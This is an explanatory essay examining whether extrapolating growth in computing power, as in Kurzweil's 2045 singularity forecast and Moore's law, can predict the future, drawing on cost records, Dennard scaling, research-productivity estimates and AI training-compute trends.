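# Can Growth in Computing Power Predict the Future? Trend Extrapolation and Its Limits

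## What does the argument from computing growth claim?

Trend extrapolation means forecasting by fitting a curve to past data and extending it beyond the last data point. The amount of computation a fixed sum of money can buy has risen for more than a century. Several writers have extended this trend to predict the dates of events well outside engineering, such as the arrival of machines as intelligent as people, or the "singularity", their name for a time when technology changes too fast for people to follow. The best-known date, 2045, comes from Ray Kurzweil, an American inventor who worked on early text and speech recognition and has written about the future of computing since the 1980s.

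An argument that leads from a rising curve in computing to a changed society has four steps:

1. Computing has grown at a rate that people can measure.
2. The growth will continue for as long as the forecast runs.
3. More computing brings more capable machines.
4. More capable machines change society, and at a matching pace.

Any of these steps can fail on its own. Engineers could run out of ways to improve chips, even if the historical record is accurate. Computers could keep getting cheaper without anyone finding out how to make them reason. Capable machines could exist but spread slowly, because firms, courts and hospitals take decades to reorganise around them. The uncertainty also accumulates with each step. If the measured growth is certain, and each of the three later steps has an 80 per cent chance of holding when the steps before it hold, the conclusion has only about a 51 per cent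 chance (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8).

Forecasters have methods other than extrapolation. They can use expert judgement, which means pooling the answers of people who know the field. They can build a causal model, which calculates a quantity from whatever produces it, such as research spending or factory capacity. They can also collect similar past cases, such as the spread of electric motors through factories, and assume the new case will go roughly the same way. Extrapolation needs only a data series and a curve, which probably explains much of its popularity.

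### Exponential growth and Moore's law

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor over equal periods of time. Its doubling time T is then constant, and its value after t years is N₀ × 2^(t/T), where N₀ is the starting value. Suppose two manufacturers each start with a computer that performs 1,000 operations a second. One adds 1,000 operations a second every two years, and the other doubles the speed every two years at the same price.

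| Years | Adding 1,000 | Doubling | Doubling, as a power of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10^3.0 |
| 10 | 6,000 | 32,000 | 10^4.5 |
| 20 | 11,000 | 1,024,000 | 10^6.0 |
| 40 | 21,000 | about 1.05 billion | 10^9.0 |

The exponent in the last column rises by 1.5 every decade. A logarithmic scale plots that exponent instead of the raw number, so equal distances on the axis represent equal multiples, and exponential growth appears as a straight line that is easy to extend. For checking the claims below, it helps to know that ten doublings multiply a number by about 1,000, and twenty doublings by about 1,000,000.

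The most famous straight line of this kind began as an observation about manufacturing cost. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, noted that putting more components on one piece of silicon makes each component cheaper, until so many chips come out defective that the cost per component rises again. Each year, some number of components per chip therefore gives the lowest cost per component. Gordon Moore, who ran research at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, put that number at about 50 in 1965 and found that it had been doubling roughly every year. He expected it to reach 65,000 by 1975. He was confident about the short term and called the longer-term rate "a bit more uncertain", though he saw no reason for it to change much within ten years.

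Ten years later, when he was at Intel, Moore broke this growth down by cause. On the annual-doubling rule, complexity should have grown about 65,000-fold between 1959 and 1975. Moore (1975), in *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, attributed a factor of 20 to larger chips and a factor of 32 to finer lines. He credited the remaining factor of about 100 to "circuit and device cleverness", mainly designers wasting less of the chip's surface. Because little wasted surface remained, he expected cleverness to add at most another factor of four. He therefore forecast that the pace would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade, the version now called Moore's law. The Computer History Museum's *1965*, an online history of the law, instead links the revision to newer data that included microprocessors, which were less dense than memory chips. Moore's own reasoning is more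 interesting for a forecaster, because he examined what had caused the growth and revised its rate before the data showed a slowdown.

Moore wrote about component counts over periods of about a decade. He predicted home computers but said nothing about machine intelligence. People now loosely use "Moore's law" for any steady exponential fall in a technology's cost, so it is easy to credit Moore with claims other people made.

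### The law of accelerating returns

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) treats technology as an evolutionary process in which each stage supplies the tools for building the next, so progress speeds up. A particular method, such as shrinking transistors, follows an S-curve: it improves slowly, then quickly, then levels off as it nears its limits. Inventors then switch to a new method, and the successive S-curves add up to one continuing exponential. This law is much broader than Moore's law and does not depend on it. Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019, when transistor features would be only a few atoms wide.

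As evidence, Kurzweil plotted the price-performance of 49 calculators and computers spanning the twentieth century, measured in calculations per second per $1,000. The machines used five successive technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, single transistors and integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, the points curved upwards. From the plot, he estimated that price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he wrote. He calls this "double" exponential growth, because the growth rate itself grows exponentially.

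He also offers a small mathematical model. Let V be computing power per dollar and W the stock of knowledge about how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V. Together these give dW/dt = kW, and the solution is an ordinary exponential. Then he lets spending on computing, N, grow exponentially as well, so that dW/dt = kNW, and the solution becomes a double exponential. (The formula printed in the essay at this point is slightly wrong: it simplifies to growth with t² in the exponent. Solving the equations correctly does give the double exponential he wants.)

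The model's conclusion depends almost entirely on the two proportionalities. Kurzweil defends the link from knowledge to computing power as conservative, because separate innovations multiply each other's effects. He gives no evidence for the link from computing power to new knowledge when he sets up the model. Suppose that easy discoveries come first, and that the rate of knowledge growth is proportional only to the square root of computing power. With constant spending, W then rises with the square of time, which is far slower than any exponential. Under the model, accelerating returns are possible if progress feeds on itself strongly enough, but data are needed to determine whether it does.

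The curve he fits to the data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

Its slope gives a doubling time of about four years in 1900, fourteen months in 2000 and eight months in 2050. From 2000 onwards, Kurzweil also switches to counting the simple calculations used in neural networks, which he estimates cost at least 100 times less than conventional ones, a gain equal to about six years of growth. On this basis, $1,000 buys the capacity of one human brain around 2023 and of the whole human race around 2049.

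### Where 2045 comes from

The singularity date itself appears in Kurzweil's 2005 book, *The Singularity Is Near*, with slightly different inputs. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, an analysis by a research group that studies AI forecasting, reconstructs the calculation. By the mid-2040s, Kurzweil projects, $1,000 will buy 10²⁶ calculations per second. He expects the world to spend about $10¹² a year on computing, up from about $10¹¹ in 2005. That is 10⁹ purchases of $1,000 each, so the machines built in a single year will perform

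10⁹ × 10²⁶ = 10³⁵ calculations per second.

For total human capacity, Kurzweil multiplies 10¹⁶ calculations per second per brain, the cautious end of his estimates, by ten billion people to get 10²⁶. Dividing 10³⁵ by 10²⁶ gives 10⁹, so one year's output of machines will have a billion times the capacity of all human brains. Kurzweil calls that the singularity.

On the same figures, the machines built in a single year equal all human brains in the early 2030s. Kurzweil writes that this will not yet be a profound enough expansion of intelligence, so he sets the threshold at a billion times all human brains, which adds well over a decade to the forecast. AI Impacts finds it unclear why disruption should wait for the larger number, which makes more sense as an upper bound. AI Impacts also notes that Kurzweil compares brains with the computers built in one year, when he should count all the computers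 in use. This error matters less, because the two figures are close if hardware lasts only a few years.

Kurzweil answers quibbles over his inputs by arguing that exponential growth soon makes up for errors in them. If a brain needs a thousand times more computing than he supposes, ten more doublings make up the difference, and at his pace those take less than ten years. He is right, and this is a real strength of the argument. But the predicted date depends heavily on the doubling time. In 2005 a personal computer managed a little over 10⁹ calculations per second, and getting from there to 10²⁶ takes about 56 doublings. At one doubling a year, the pace Kurzweil reported at the time, the trend would reach 10²⁶ around 2061. At one every two years, it would get there around 2118. To arrive by 2045, the doubling time has to average eight and a half months for forty years, so computing growth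 would have to speed up a good deal from its 2005 trend.

Kurzweil says that brain-scale hardware is "necessary but not sufficient" for human-level intelligence, which also requires the right software. He expected that software to come from reverse-engineering the brain, and he supported this with more growth curves, which showed the resolution of brain scanners and the size of brain databases both doubling about once a year. The step from computing power to capable machines therefore depends on a second extrapolation, of progress in neuroscience. AI Impacts objects that he never places software on the same timeline as hardware, so a reader cannot tell whether both would be ready at the same time.

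Retellings tend to lose these details. A common one says that $1,000 will buy a billion times the power of all human brains in 2045. That is a billion times Kurzweil's projection, in which $1,000 buys about the power of all human brains and the billionfold figure comes from spending a trillion dollars. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a critical account, describes the singularity as the point where a mathematical function breaks down, usually by shooting off towards infinity, and presents Kurzweil's law as a proof that the event is inevitable. Kurzweil writes with great confidence, but he also writes that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture", and that growth rates stay finite. He is correct about his own curve, since even a double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date. His publisher's description of a later book keeps the 2045 date but gives the increase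 in human intelligence as "a millionfold", where he had earlier written of a billionfold increase.

### Others who argue from the trend

Accounts of the singularity usually start with the mathematician John von Neumann. The source is one sentence in *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, an obituary by his friend Stanislaw Ulam (1958). Ulam recalls a conversation about the accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity" beyond which human affairs could not continue as before. He gives no date, data or computing trend. Later writers quoted Ulam's paraphrase as von Neumann's own words. Smith, in *One-a-Day Comments on AI Quotes in Forbes*, points out that a *Forbes* article attributed the words to von Neumann in 1958, the year after he died.

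On the next page, Ulam writes that von Neumann used his detailed knowledge of history to forecast politics by "a sort of analytic continuation". In mathematics, analytic continuation extends a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Ulam calls most of von Neumann's guesses about the approach and course of the Second World War "amazingly correct". Almost as soon as the war ended, von Neumann judged another calamity extremely likely, but it did not happen.

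The computing version of the argument took shape in the 1990s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, wrote *The coming technological Singularity* (1993) for a symposium that NASA co-sponsored. He predicted greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years and said he based this "largely" on the steady improvement of hardware. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar argument in 1997. He estimated the brain's computing power and asked when affordable machines would match it.

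More recent versions of the argument start from existing AI systems. In "Situational Awareness" (2024), Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, measured in powers of ten the growth in training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. He added the gains from better algorithms, extended both trends, and concluded that AI able to do the work of an AI researcher was plausible by 2027. In 2025 METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published a chart that plots the length of the tasks AI systems can complete, measured in human working time, against each system's release date. Through 2025 and 2026 commentators extended METR's line to month-long projects and sometimes to whole occupations. Because the chart plots measured performance rather than computing, they don't need to link computing to capability, but they still have to assume that the trend will continue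 and that society will keep up with it.

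## How fast has information processing grown?

Researchers have measured the growth of computing many times, and the doubling times they report run from five months to more than twenty years. Much of the spread arises because popular charts put different quantities under one name:

- **Transistor density:** how many transistors fit on a chip.
- **Speed:** how many operations a machine completes in a second.
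- **Price-performance:** speed per dollar, the quantity on Kurzweil's chart.
- **Total capacity:** the combined speed of all the machines in use.
- **Training compute:** the operations that go into one AI model.

A chip with twice the transistors is not necessarily twice as fast. Total capacity and training compute can also rise even if chips don't improve, because people can buy more chips.

### The dispute over Moore's law

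In 2002 the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi argued in *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* that Moore's Law had no end in sight because it had never described the chip industry accurately. He traced how the law's meaning had changed. In 1975 Moore himself switched from counting components on the chips with the lowest cost per component to counting them on the most complex chips anyone could make. In the 1980s people began to describe the law as a doubling of transistors every 18 months. During the 1990s they applied the same 18 months to the power of microprocessors, and then to the computing power a fixed sum could buy. These are separate claims, and each needs its own data.

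Tuomi also rechecked Moore's numbers. The last point on the 1975 chart was a memory chip that stored 16,384 bits. Moore plotted it at about 32,000 components, but counted about 64,000 in his breakdown of causes. With 32,000, the factor of 100 that he credited to clever design drops to 50. The chip was also not typical, since Intel stopped making it after a few months. On a chart that Moore published in 1979, most of Intel's recent chips were below the line by a factor of between 10 and 1,000.

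Ethan Mollick (2006), in *Establishing Moore's Law*, likewise describes a series of laws, each replacing the last as the industry changed. He judges Moore's 1975 forecast more favorably. Moore had expected a new kind of memory chip to use up the remaining room for clever design. The chip failed because natural background radiation disturbed it, so the slowdown came almost at once and chips held fewer components than Moore had predicted. Even so, his two-year doubling time was about right by the late 1970s.

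*Accounting for Growth in the Information Age* reports that the first logic chip, in 1971, had 2,300 transistors and the Pentium 4, in November 2000, had 42 million. That is about one doubling every two years. Doubling every 18 months would have produced a chip with 1.5 billion transistors, 36 times the actual number, so Tuomi was right to reject the popular version of Moore's law. Moore's own two-year rule gives 53 million, which is close for a 29-year forecast, so "never valid" is too harsh a verdict on that rule. However, two endpoints can't show whether growth was steady in between.

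Kurzweil replied that Tuomi had used the wrong measures, since Kurzweil's law concerns price-performance, not transistor counts. That is fair, but it doesn't answer all of Tuomi's paper, which also examined processor performance and the quality-adjusted cost of computing. Judging between them requires a long record of the cost of computing.

### Two centuries of computing costs

The Yale economist William Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled a record of computing speed and cost from 253 devices, running from early calculators to the personal computers of 2006. He measured speed relative to a person working by hand, who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80. No single test covers the whole period, so he linked several together. He used addition times for the earliest machines, a formula combining memory, word length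 and calculation time for those built between the Second World War and about 1975, and standard sets of test programs for later ones. To calculate cost, he spread each machine's price over its working life, assumed 2,000 hours of use a year, and added operating costs where he could.

Errors could build up along a chain like this, so Nordhaus checked the end result directly. A colleague timed an ordinary Dell computer on 100 billion multiplications and a trillion additions. The timings implied that it was 4.7 × 10¹¹ times as fast as hand calculation. The linked index had given 4.1 × 10¹¹, which is remarkably close for a comparison across eleven powers of ten.

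Between 1850 and 2006 the cost of a given amount of computing fell by a factor of about seven trillion, after inflation. Nearly all of the fall came after a break in the trend around 1944. The mechanical calculators of the 1920s and 1930s had improved on a skilled clerk by perhaps a factor of ten. As late as 1946, at a contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion added columns of fifty numbers in 75 seconds on average, while the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator in Japan needed 120. The early data are thin, however. Nordhaus found reasonably reliable figures for both price and performance for only 12 of 32 technologies from before 1940.

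The growth rates he fitted to each period convert into these doubling times:

| Period | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|
| Before 1945 | no clear growth |
| 1945–1955 | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 1.1 years |

Computing per dollar has doubled about every 18 months on average since 1945. The loosest version of Moore's law, which is also the furthest from what Moore wrote, has therefore been roughly right over six decades.

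Official statistics show slower growth. The US government's price index for personal computers implies a doubling every 2.4 years from 1990 to 2004, while Nordhaus's series gives 1.2 years for 1990 to 2002. Government statisticians adjust prices for features such as memory and disk size, whereas Nordhaus measures how fast machines complete tasks. A computer's price also covers much besides computing. In late 2005, for example, an $809 Dell contained a $218 Intel processor. Estimates of the doubling time can therefore differ by a factor of two without either relying on bad data.

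The figures support Tuomi's view that growth has not been steady. The doubling time varied more than threefold from one decade to another, which is a serious problem for anyone extrapolating the trend. A forecaster in 1985 who projected the previous ten years forward would have expected a ninefold improvement by 1995, but the improvement was about 1,700-fold according to Nordhaus's fitted trend.

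Kurzweil was right that price-performance had grown extraordinarily fast through several changes of technology. But the record doesn't support the smooth acceleration he drew across the whole century. He estimated that computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, which would multiply it by about 10,000. In Nordhaus's data, the typical machine of the 1940s delivered less than four times as much computing per dollar as the typical machine of 1900 to 1939. If computing per dollar barely grows for decades and then starts growing quickly, a single curve fitted to both periods will bend upwards, even if growth didn't accelerate within either one.

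### Slower gains since 2005

Cambridge economists Coyle and Hampton (2023) extended the record to 2022 in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*. They used an industry-standard set of tests to measure central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips that run most software. For graphics processing units (GPUs), which perform many calculations in parallel and now do much of the computation in AI, they used data from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI.

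Their percentages need care. They report that CPU costs fell by 19.5 per cent a year in 2000–2005, but this is a base-10 logarithm, and in ordinary terms the fall was 36 per cent a year. Nordhaus uses natural logarithms. Anyone who sets his 61 per cent beside their 19.5 will see a collapse that didn't happen. Doubling times avoid the problem:

| Period | CPUs | GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 1.5 years | no data |
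| 2005–2015 | 3.4 years | 2.1 years (from 2006) |
| 2015–2022 | 21 years | 3.7 years |

The 21-year doubling time overstates the slowdown because it averages four tests, and on one of them, which times a single task in decimal arithmetic, computing became more expensive after 2015. Without that test, the doubling time is about eight years. Chip shortages from 2020 may also have kept prices up, and the tests mostly cover high-end servers. Still, the slowdown began before the shortages, and it also occurred in GPUs.

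A combined figure for all chips depends on how much weight GPUs get. Coyle and Hampton had no data on how much computing people do on each type of chip, so they tried different assumptions. Computing per dollar was doubling every 16 years after 2015 if GPUs made up 5 per cent of all computing by 2022, and every 3.6 years if they made up half. The first figure suits questions about office software, and the second suits questions about AI.

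### Kurzweil's projection for 2023

Kurzweil's 2001 formula gives 10¹⁶ calculations per second per $1,000 for 2023. An appendix to his 2024 book, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, lists the record-holders for price-performance, from a German machine of 1939 to Google's TPU v5e chip of 2023. *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025), an essay published on the twentieth anniversary of his earlier book, compares the formula with this list and finds that the actual 2023 figure was two powers of ten lower, or roughly 10¹⁴.

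The formula reaches 10¹⁴ in mid-2016, so by 2023 the hardware was six or seven years behind. That is a fairly modest delay for a curve drawn in 2001. But the comparison favors the formula, because Google designed its TPUs for the matrix calculations used in machine learning, which suits the simple neural-network operations that Kurzweil chose to count. A general-purpose computer would have fallen further behind.

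The gap is likely to widen. Kurzweil's curve requires a doubling every 11 months in 2023 and a faster pace after that, whereas Coyle and Hampton found a doubling time of 3.7 years for GPUs. At their rate, 10¹⁴ in 2023 would grow to a little under 10¹⁶ by 2045. *Halfway to the Singularity* gives 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ as the most likely range and 10¹⁹ as the most one could hope for. Kurzweil's date for the singularity requires 10²⁶. The sudden speed-up in the decade after 1985 is a reason to distrust the slower extrapolation too, but even 22 years at that pace would add only about seven of the twelve powers of ten that Kurzweil's date requires.

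### The world's total capacity

In *The World's Technological Capacity to Store, Communicate, and Compute Information*, Hilbert and López (2011) estimated the world's total capacity for each of these between 1986 and 2007. Unlike price-performance, these totals reflect how many machines people own. Hilbert and López tracked 60 technologies, including paper, vinyl records, television, telephones and computers, using more than 1,100 sources. They converted storage and communication into bits, after allowing for the best available compression, so that a newspaper and a hard disk could be added together. They measured computing in instructions per second.

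A year later Hilbert and López (2012), in *How to Measure the World's Technological Capacity to Communicate, Store, and Compute Information*, published slightly revised growth rates:

| Capacity, 1986–2007 | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Computing, specialised chips | 86% | 1.1 years |
| Computing, general-purpose machines | 61% | 1.5 years |
| Two-way telecommunication | 28% | 2.8 years |
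| Storage | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Broadcasting | 7% | 10 years |

The original paper gave growth rates of 58 per cent for general-purpose computing and 23 per cent for storage, so the revisions don't change the overall pattern. Computing grew far faster than other ways of handling information, while broadcasting, which carried well over 90 per cent of all the information sent, grew about as fast as the world economy. Someone could therefore argue that "information technology" was exploding, or that it wasn't, by choosing computing or television as the example.

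The makeup of the computing total also changed. General-purpose machines provided 41 per cent of it in 1986 but only 3 per cent by 2007, when graphics chips, which at the time mostly drew images on screens, had become the largest part. Hilbert and López measured the capacity of installed machines, so a graphics chip counts in full even if its owner uses the computer only to write letters.

*Halfway to the Singularity* contains an argument that seems to support Kurzweil. It uses the world totals from the 2011 study, which rose 42-fold from 1986 to 1993, 81-fold in the next seven years and 130-fold in the seven after that. If the acceleration continued, the machines built each year in the mid-2040s would reach 10³⁵ operations per second, the number in Kurzweil's calculation. But the essay also expresses doubt that a trend from 1986 to 2007 can be extended so far. Part of the acceleration probably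 came from the shift towards graphics chips, and that shift, from 59 to 97 per cent of the total, can't be repeated.

### Training compute and the money behind it

The computing used to train AI models has grown faster than any of these series. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimates that training compute for notable models doubles about every five months, or grows roughly fivefold each year. It also reports that hardware costs fall by 30 per cent a year, so a dollar buys about 1.4 times as much computing as it did a year earlier. Cheaper hardware alone would take about two years to double training compute.

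Supercomputers showed similar growth. Nordhaus notes that the world's fastest machine became 4,700 times faster between June 1993 and November 2006, which means its speed doubled every 13 months. The 2006 record-holder, IBM's Blue Gene/L, was fast because it had 131,072 processors as well as because of the quality of its chips.

For an AI model, the relation is

training compute = money spent on chips × operations per second per dollar × seconds of training.

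Operations per second here means the number the chips actually perform, which is always below their rated maximum. The *AI Index* figures allow a rough split between the three factors. The power needed for training doubles each year, and chips perform about 40 per cent more operations for the same energy, so the hardware behind a training run gets 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 times faster each year. Cheaper chips account for a factor of 1.4 of this, and higher spending for the other factor of about 2. Training compute grows about 5.3-fold each year, so the remaining factor of 1.9 must come from longer runs and from keeping the chips busier.

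That last factor is uncertain because it includes the errors in all the others. If training compute doubled every six months instead of five, the factor would drop to 1.4. Cheaper chips account for about a fifth of the growth on a logarithmic scale, which is a more robust estimate. With Coyle and Hampton's slower rate for GPUs, the share would be closer to a tenth.

The three factors have very different prospects. Run length, for example, has a limit, because a company that wants a model by a fixed date can do better by waiting for faster hardware than by starting too early. If the available speed grows at a continuous rate g per year, a run of L years ending on that date performs an amount of computing proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. With hardware getting 2.8 times faster each year, g is about 1.03, and the best run lasts slightly less than a year. Epoch AI set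 out this reasoning in 2022. A company whose runs last three months could lengthen them about fourfold before it would do better to wait. If run length grows 1.9 times a year, that takes roughly two years.

Spending has more room to grow, but a budget that doubles every year goes from $1 billion to $1 trillion in a decade. Only cheaper chips could sustain growth without longer runs or larger budgets, and they contribute the least of the three. Training compute would rise about 17-million-fold in ten years if it kept doubling every five months, but 32-fold if only the improvement in chips continued, at one doubling every two years. Anyone who extends the training-compute curve by a decade is therefore implicitly forecasting investment.

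## Why would the growth continue?

In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), the philosopher Karl Popper criticised the idea that history follows laws, and that people who discover them can predict its course. He thought its supporters had confused laws with trends. A law holds at all times and places, while a trend describes what has happened in one place over one period. Predicting an event from a law also requires the facts of the case, which Popper called initial conditions. For example, if a law gives the heaviest weight that a certain kind of thread can carry, a person must also know the kind of thread and the weight hanging from it to predict that it will break.

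In a passage quoted by the blog Farnam Street, Popper wrote that even a trend that can be explained lasts only as long as "certain specific initial conditions" do, and that these conditions may themselves be trends.

Moore's law is a trend in this sense. Kurzweil makes a stronger claim for his own law, that exponential growth is a feature of "any evolutionary process", including technology. Popper denied that there could be a law of evolution. He argued that life on Earth and human society have each evolved only once, and that a description of one unique process isn't a law. That is probably too strict, because people can compare many technologies and look for regularities among them. But his distinction between laws and trends is still useful, because it gives forecasters a reason to find the conditions that produced a trend and ask how long they will last. Chips improved because smaller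 transistors worked better, the industry planned for the same rate of progress, and companies kept expanding their research.

### Dennard scaling and its end

In 1974 Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, worked out with colleagues what happens when a manufacturer shrinks every part of a transistor and lowers its voltage by the same factor. Suppose the factor is 0.7, which is about one generation of chips. Each transistor then takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Each one also switches about 1.4 times as fast. The energy of a switch is proportional to C × V², where C is the capacitance (how much charge the transistor holds per volt) and V is the voltage. Both fall to 0.7 of their old values, so the energy falls to 0.7³, or about a third. The power that each square millimetre of the chip uses changes by a factor of

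(1/0.7²) × (1/0.7) × 0.7³ = 1.

Under Dennard scaling, a new chip has twice the transistors and runs 40 per cent faster without getting hotter. This is a large part of why each generation of computers ran old programs faster.

In practice, manufacturers did not follow the theory exactly. *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) examines two decades of microprocessors. Manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had switched from nMOS circuits to CMOS circuits, which used about a tenth of the power. After that, the voltage fell in line with transistor size. But designers also doubled the clock frequency with each generation, when smaller transistors alone would have given a factor of 1.4, and the power per unit area rose 30-fold. Some of the speed-up in those years therefore came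 from letting chips run hotter, which couldn't continue for long.

Then the supply voltage stopped falling. A transistor turns on when its gate voltage passes a threshold, but a small current leaks through even below it. Lowering the threshold increases this leakage exponentially, roughly tenfold for every 60 to 100 millivolts at room temperature. Shrinking the transistor doesn't help, because the effect comes from heat. By 2005 designers were choosing the threshold by weighing speed against leakage, and the best compromise left leakage power at about 30 per cent of the power that did useful work. Without a lower threshold, reducing the supply voltage mainly makes the chip slower.

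Until the 130-nanometre generation, manufacturers had used about 10 volts per micrometre of feature size. That rule would have required 0.45 volts at 45 nanometres, but manufacturers struggled to get below one volt, according to The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026). The insulating layer under the gate had also become so thin that current leaked through it, at less than seven atoms thick. The Shape of Code dates the end of Dennard scaling to 2007, when clock frequencies stopped rising. That year manufacturers redesigned the gate around a new insulator containing hafnium, and they kept shrinking transistors. But at a constant voltage, each generation's energy per switch falls only to 0.7 times that of the previous one, so the power per unit area rises to 1.4 times its previous level even if the clock frequency stays the same.

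Dennard's original paper contains a warning about leakage. *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, a comment on an online forum, quotes the paper's statement that a transistor's behaviour below the threshold "does not scale as desired". The comment adds that engineers knew about such limits long before they became critical, but could not tell whether somebody would find a way round them. Someone who looked at the causes could therefore have known in 1974 that this trend would end, and roughly why, but would have found it much harder to predict when.

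Designers responded with parallelism. Horowitz and colleagues explain that each operation uses less energy on a slower circuit, so two circuits running at half speed do as much work as one at full speed with less energy. This only helps with work that divides into many separate pieces. Neural network training divides well, unlike the work of most office software, and this probably helps explain why computing per dollar kept improving faster on GPUs than on CPUs.

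### A forecast that became a target

A new generation of chips needs new lithography machines, materials and design software, and different companies make each one. None of them wants to pay for a product that is ready two years before everything else. From 1992, the US chip industry published a shared roadmap of what each part of the supply chain would have to achieve, and by when, for chips to keep improving on schedule. The roadmap became international in 1998, and the last edition came out in 2016.

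The roadmap made Moore's law partly self-fulfilling. A manufacturer that expected its rivals to double their transistor counts in two years had to plan to do the same, and its suppliers knew what it would buy. Kurzweil quotes Randy Isaac, then head of basic science at IBM, who called Moore's law "a set of industry expectations and goals", though Kurzweil looks for a deeper cause.

The history of chip sizes gives some support to Isaac's argument. Transistor density doubled about every three years before the mid-1990s and about every year and a half for some years afterwards. The number of transistors per chip stayed much closer to a two-year doubling, because manufacturers made larger chips while density lagged. That is what one would expect if companies were aiming for a two-year doubling, although they also had other reasons to make larger chips.

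A shared target can keep a trend steady while there are still several ways to meet it, but it can't remove a physical limit. Dennard scaling, for example, ended midway through the roadmap's life.

### More researchers for each doubling

The number of people working on chips grew enormously over the same decades. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) estimates that doubling chip density now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

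In a 2017 working-paper version, Bloom and colleagues explain how they got this figure. They added up the research spending of 30 chip makers and 11 equipment makers, then divided it by the average pay of highly educated workers to get an "effective" number of researchers. They assumed transistor counts had grown at a constant 35 per cent a year, doubling every two years. On that assumption, research productivity, which they define as the growth rate divided by the number of researchers, fell 18-fold between 1971 and 2014, halving about every ten years.

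The fall is large in every version of the calculation, but its size depends on which spending the total includes. If the total includes only the share of each firm's research that its patents link to semiconductors, the fall is by a factor of 8. For Intel alone the factor is 347, but Intel did only 0.4 per cent of the industry's research in 1971, so that figure mostly reflects the growth of one company.

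Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short comment on the paper, objects to the word "harder" in the paper's title. After about 25 doublings, chips were some 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s. The comment argues that nobody should be surprised if going from 32 million to 64 million takes more people than the first doubling did, and that economists have no reason to treat exponential growth as the normal case. This is a fair complaint about the title, but it also weakens the case for extending the curve, because it implies that exponential growth should never have been expected without ever more effort.

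Bloom and colleagues also describe the pattern with an equation. Let A be the density of chips and S the number of researchers. Then

growth rate of A = α × S / A^β,

where α is a constant and β measures how quickly each further gain gets harder. If β is zero, a fixed number of researchers can keep up exponential growth for ever. For chips, they estimate β at 0.2. At that value, research effort has to grow by about 7 per cent a year to keep density growing by 35 per cent.

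The equation also gives a rough estimate of progress without the extra researchers. If the industry had kept its 1971 workforce, density would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014 instead of about three-million-fold, and by then it would have been doubling only every eight years. Moore's law therefore depended on another exponential trend, the growth in research, as Popper had allowed. Research budgets can't outgrow the rest of the economy indefinitely.

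### Computers that help design computers

Kurzweil has an answer to this. Engineers use computers to design better computers, so the growth of computing increases the research effort by itself. Suppose that computing power keeps pace with chip density, and that it multiplies the effective number of researchers by A^γ. With a fixed human workforce, the growth rate is then proportional to A^(γ − β), and the outcome depends on which exponent is larger:

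- If γ is smaller than β, growth slows down unless companies hire more people.
- If γ equals β, growth stays exponential with no new hiring.
- If γ is larger than β, growth keeps accelerating, and the equation reaches infinity at a finite date.

With β at 0.2, each doubling of computing power has to raise research effort by only about 15 per cent (2^0.2 ≈ 1.15) to sustain exponential growth. This is probably the best argument in Kurzweil's favour.

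However, chip designers were already using computers throughout the period that Bloom and colleagues measured. If better design tools made researchers more productive, the 18-fold fall in research productivity and the 0.2 already include that gain. The feedback would therefore have to become stronger than it was between 1971 and 2014, by about 15 per cent of research effort for each doubling.

Kurzweil's equations are equivalent to setting β to zero. In his fuller model, growth also speeds up in proportion to spending on computing. With research spending as a proxy, this model fits the data badly. An 18-fold rise in research effort should have made growth 18 times as fast, with chip density doubling every six weeks by 2014.

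Outside computing, the feedback would have to be much stronger. For the US economy as a whole, the estimate of β is 3.4, so each doubling of productivity would have to bring a more than tenfold increase in research effort to sustain growth. AI systems that can do research themselves might provide far stronger feedback than design software did, but they would still need factories to make the chips they designed and time to test them.

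### Does a new technology always take over?

Kurzweil responds to the objection about physical limits by pointing to the succession of five technologies on his chart, with an example of each. Electromechanical machines processed the US censuses of 1890 and 1900, and relay machines helped break German codes in the Second World War. In 1952 CBS used a vacuum-tube computer to predict Eisenhower's election. Transistor computers supported the first space launches, and integrated circuits made the personal computer possible. Kurzweil also considers the objection that exponential growth stops when resources run out, as it does for rabbits in a new habitat. He answers that technology draws on better tools and human ingenuity, and that neither is likely to run out this century.

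The switch to CMOS supports his argument, although it isn't on his list. Engineers invented CMOS in 1963, about twenty years before manufacturers needed it in the 1980s to replace nMOS chips, which were becoming too hot.

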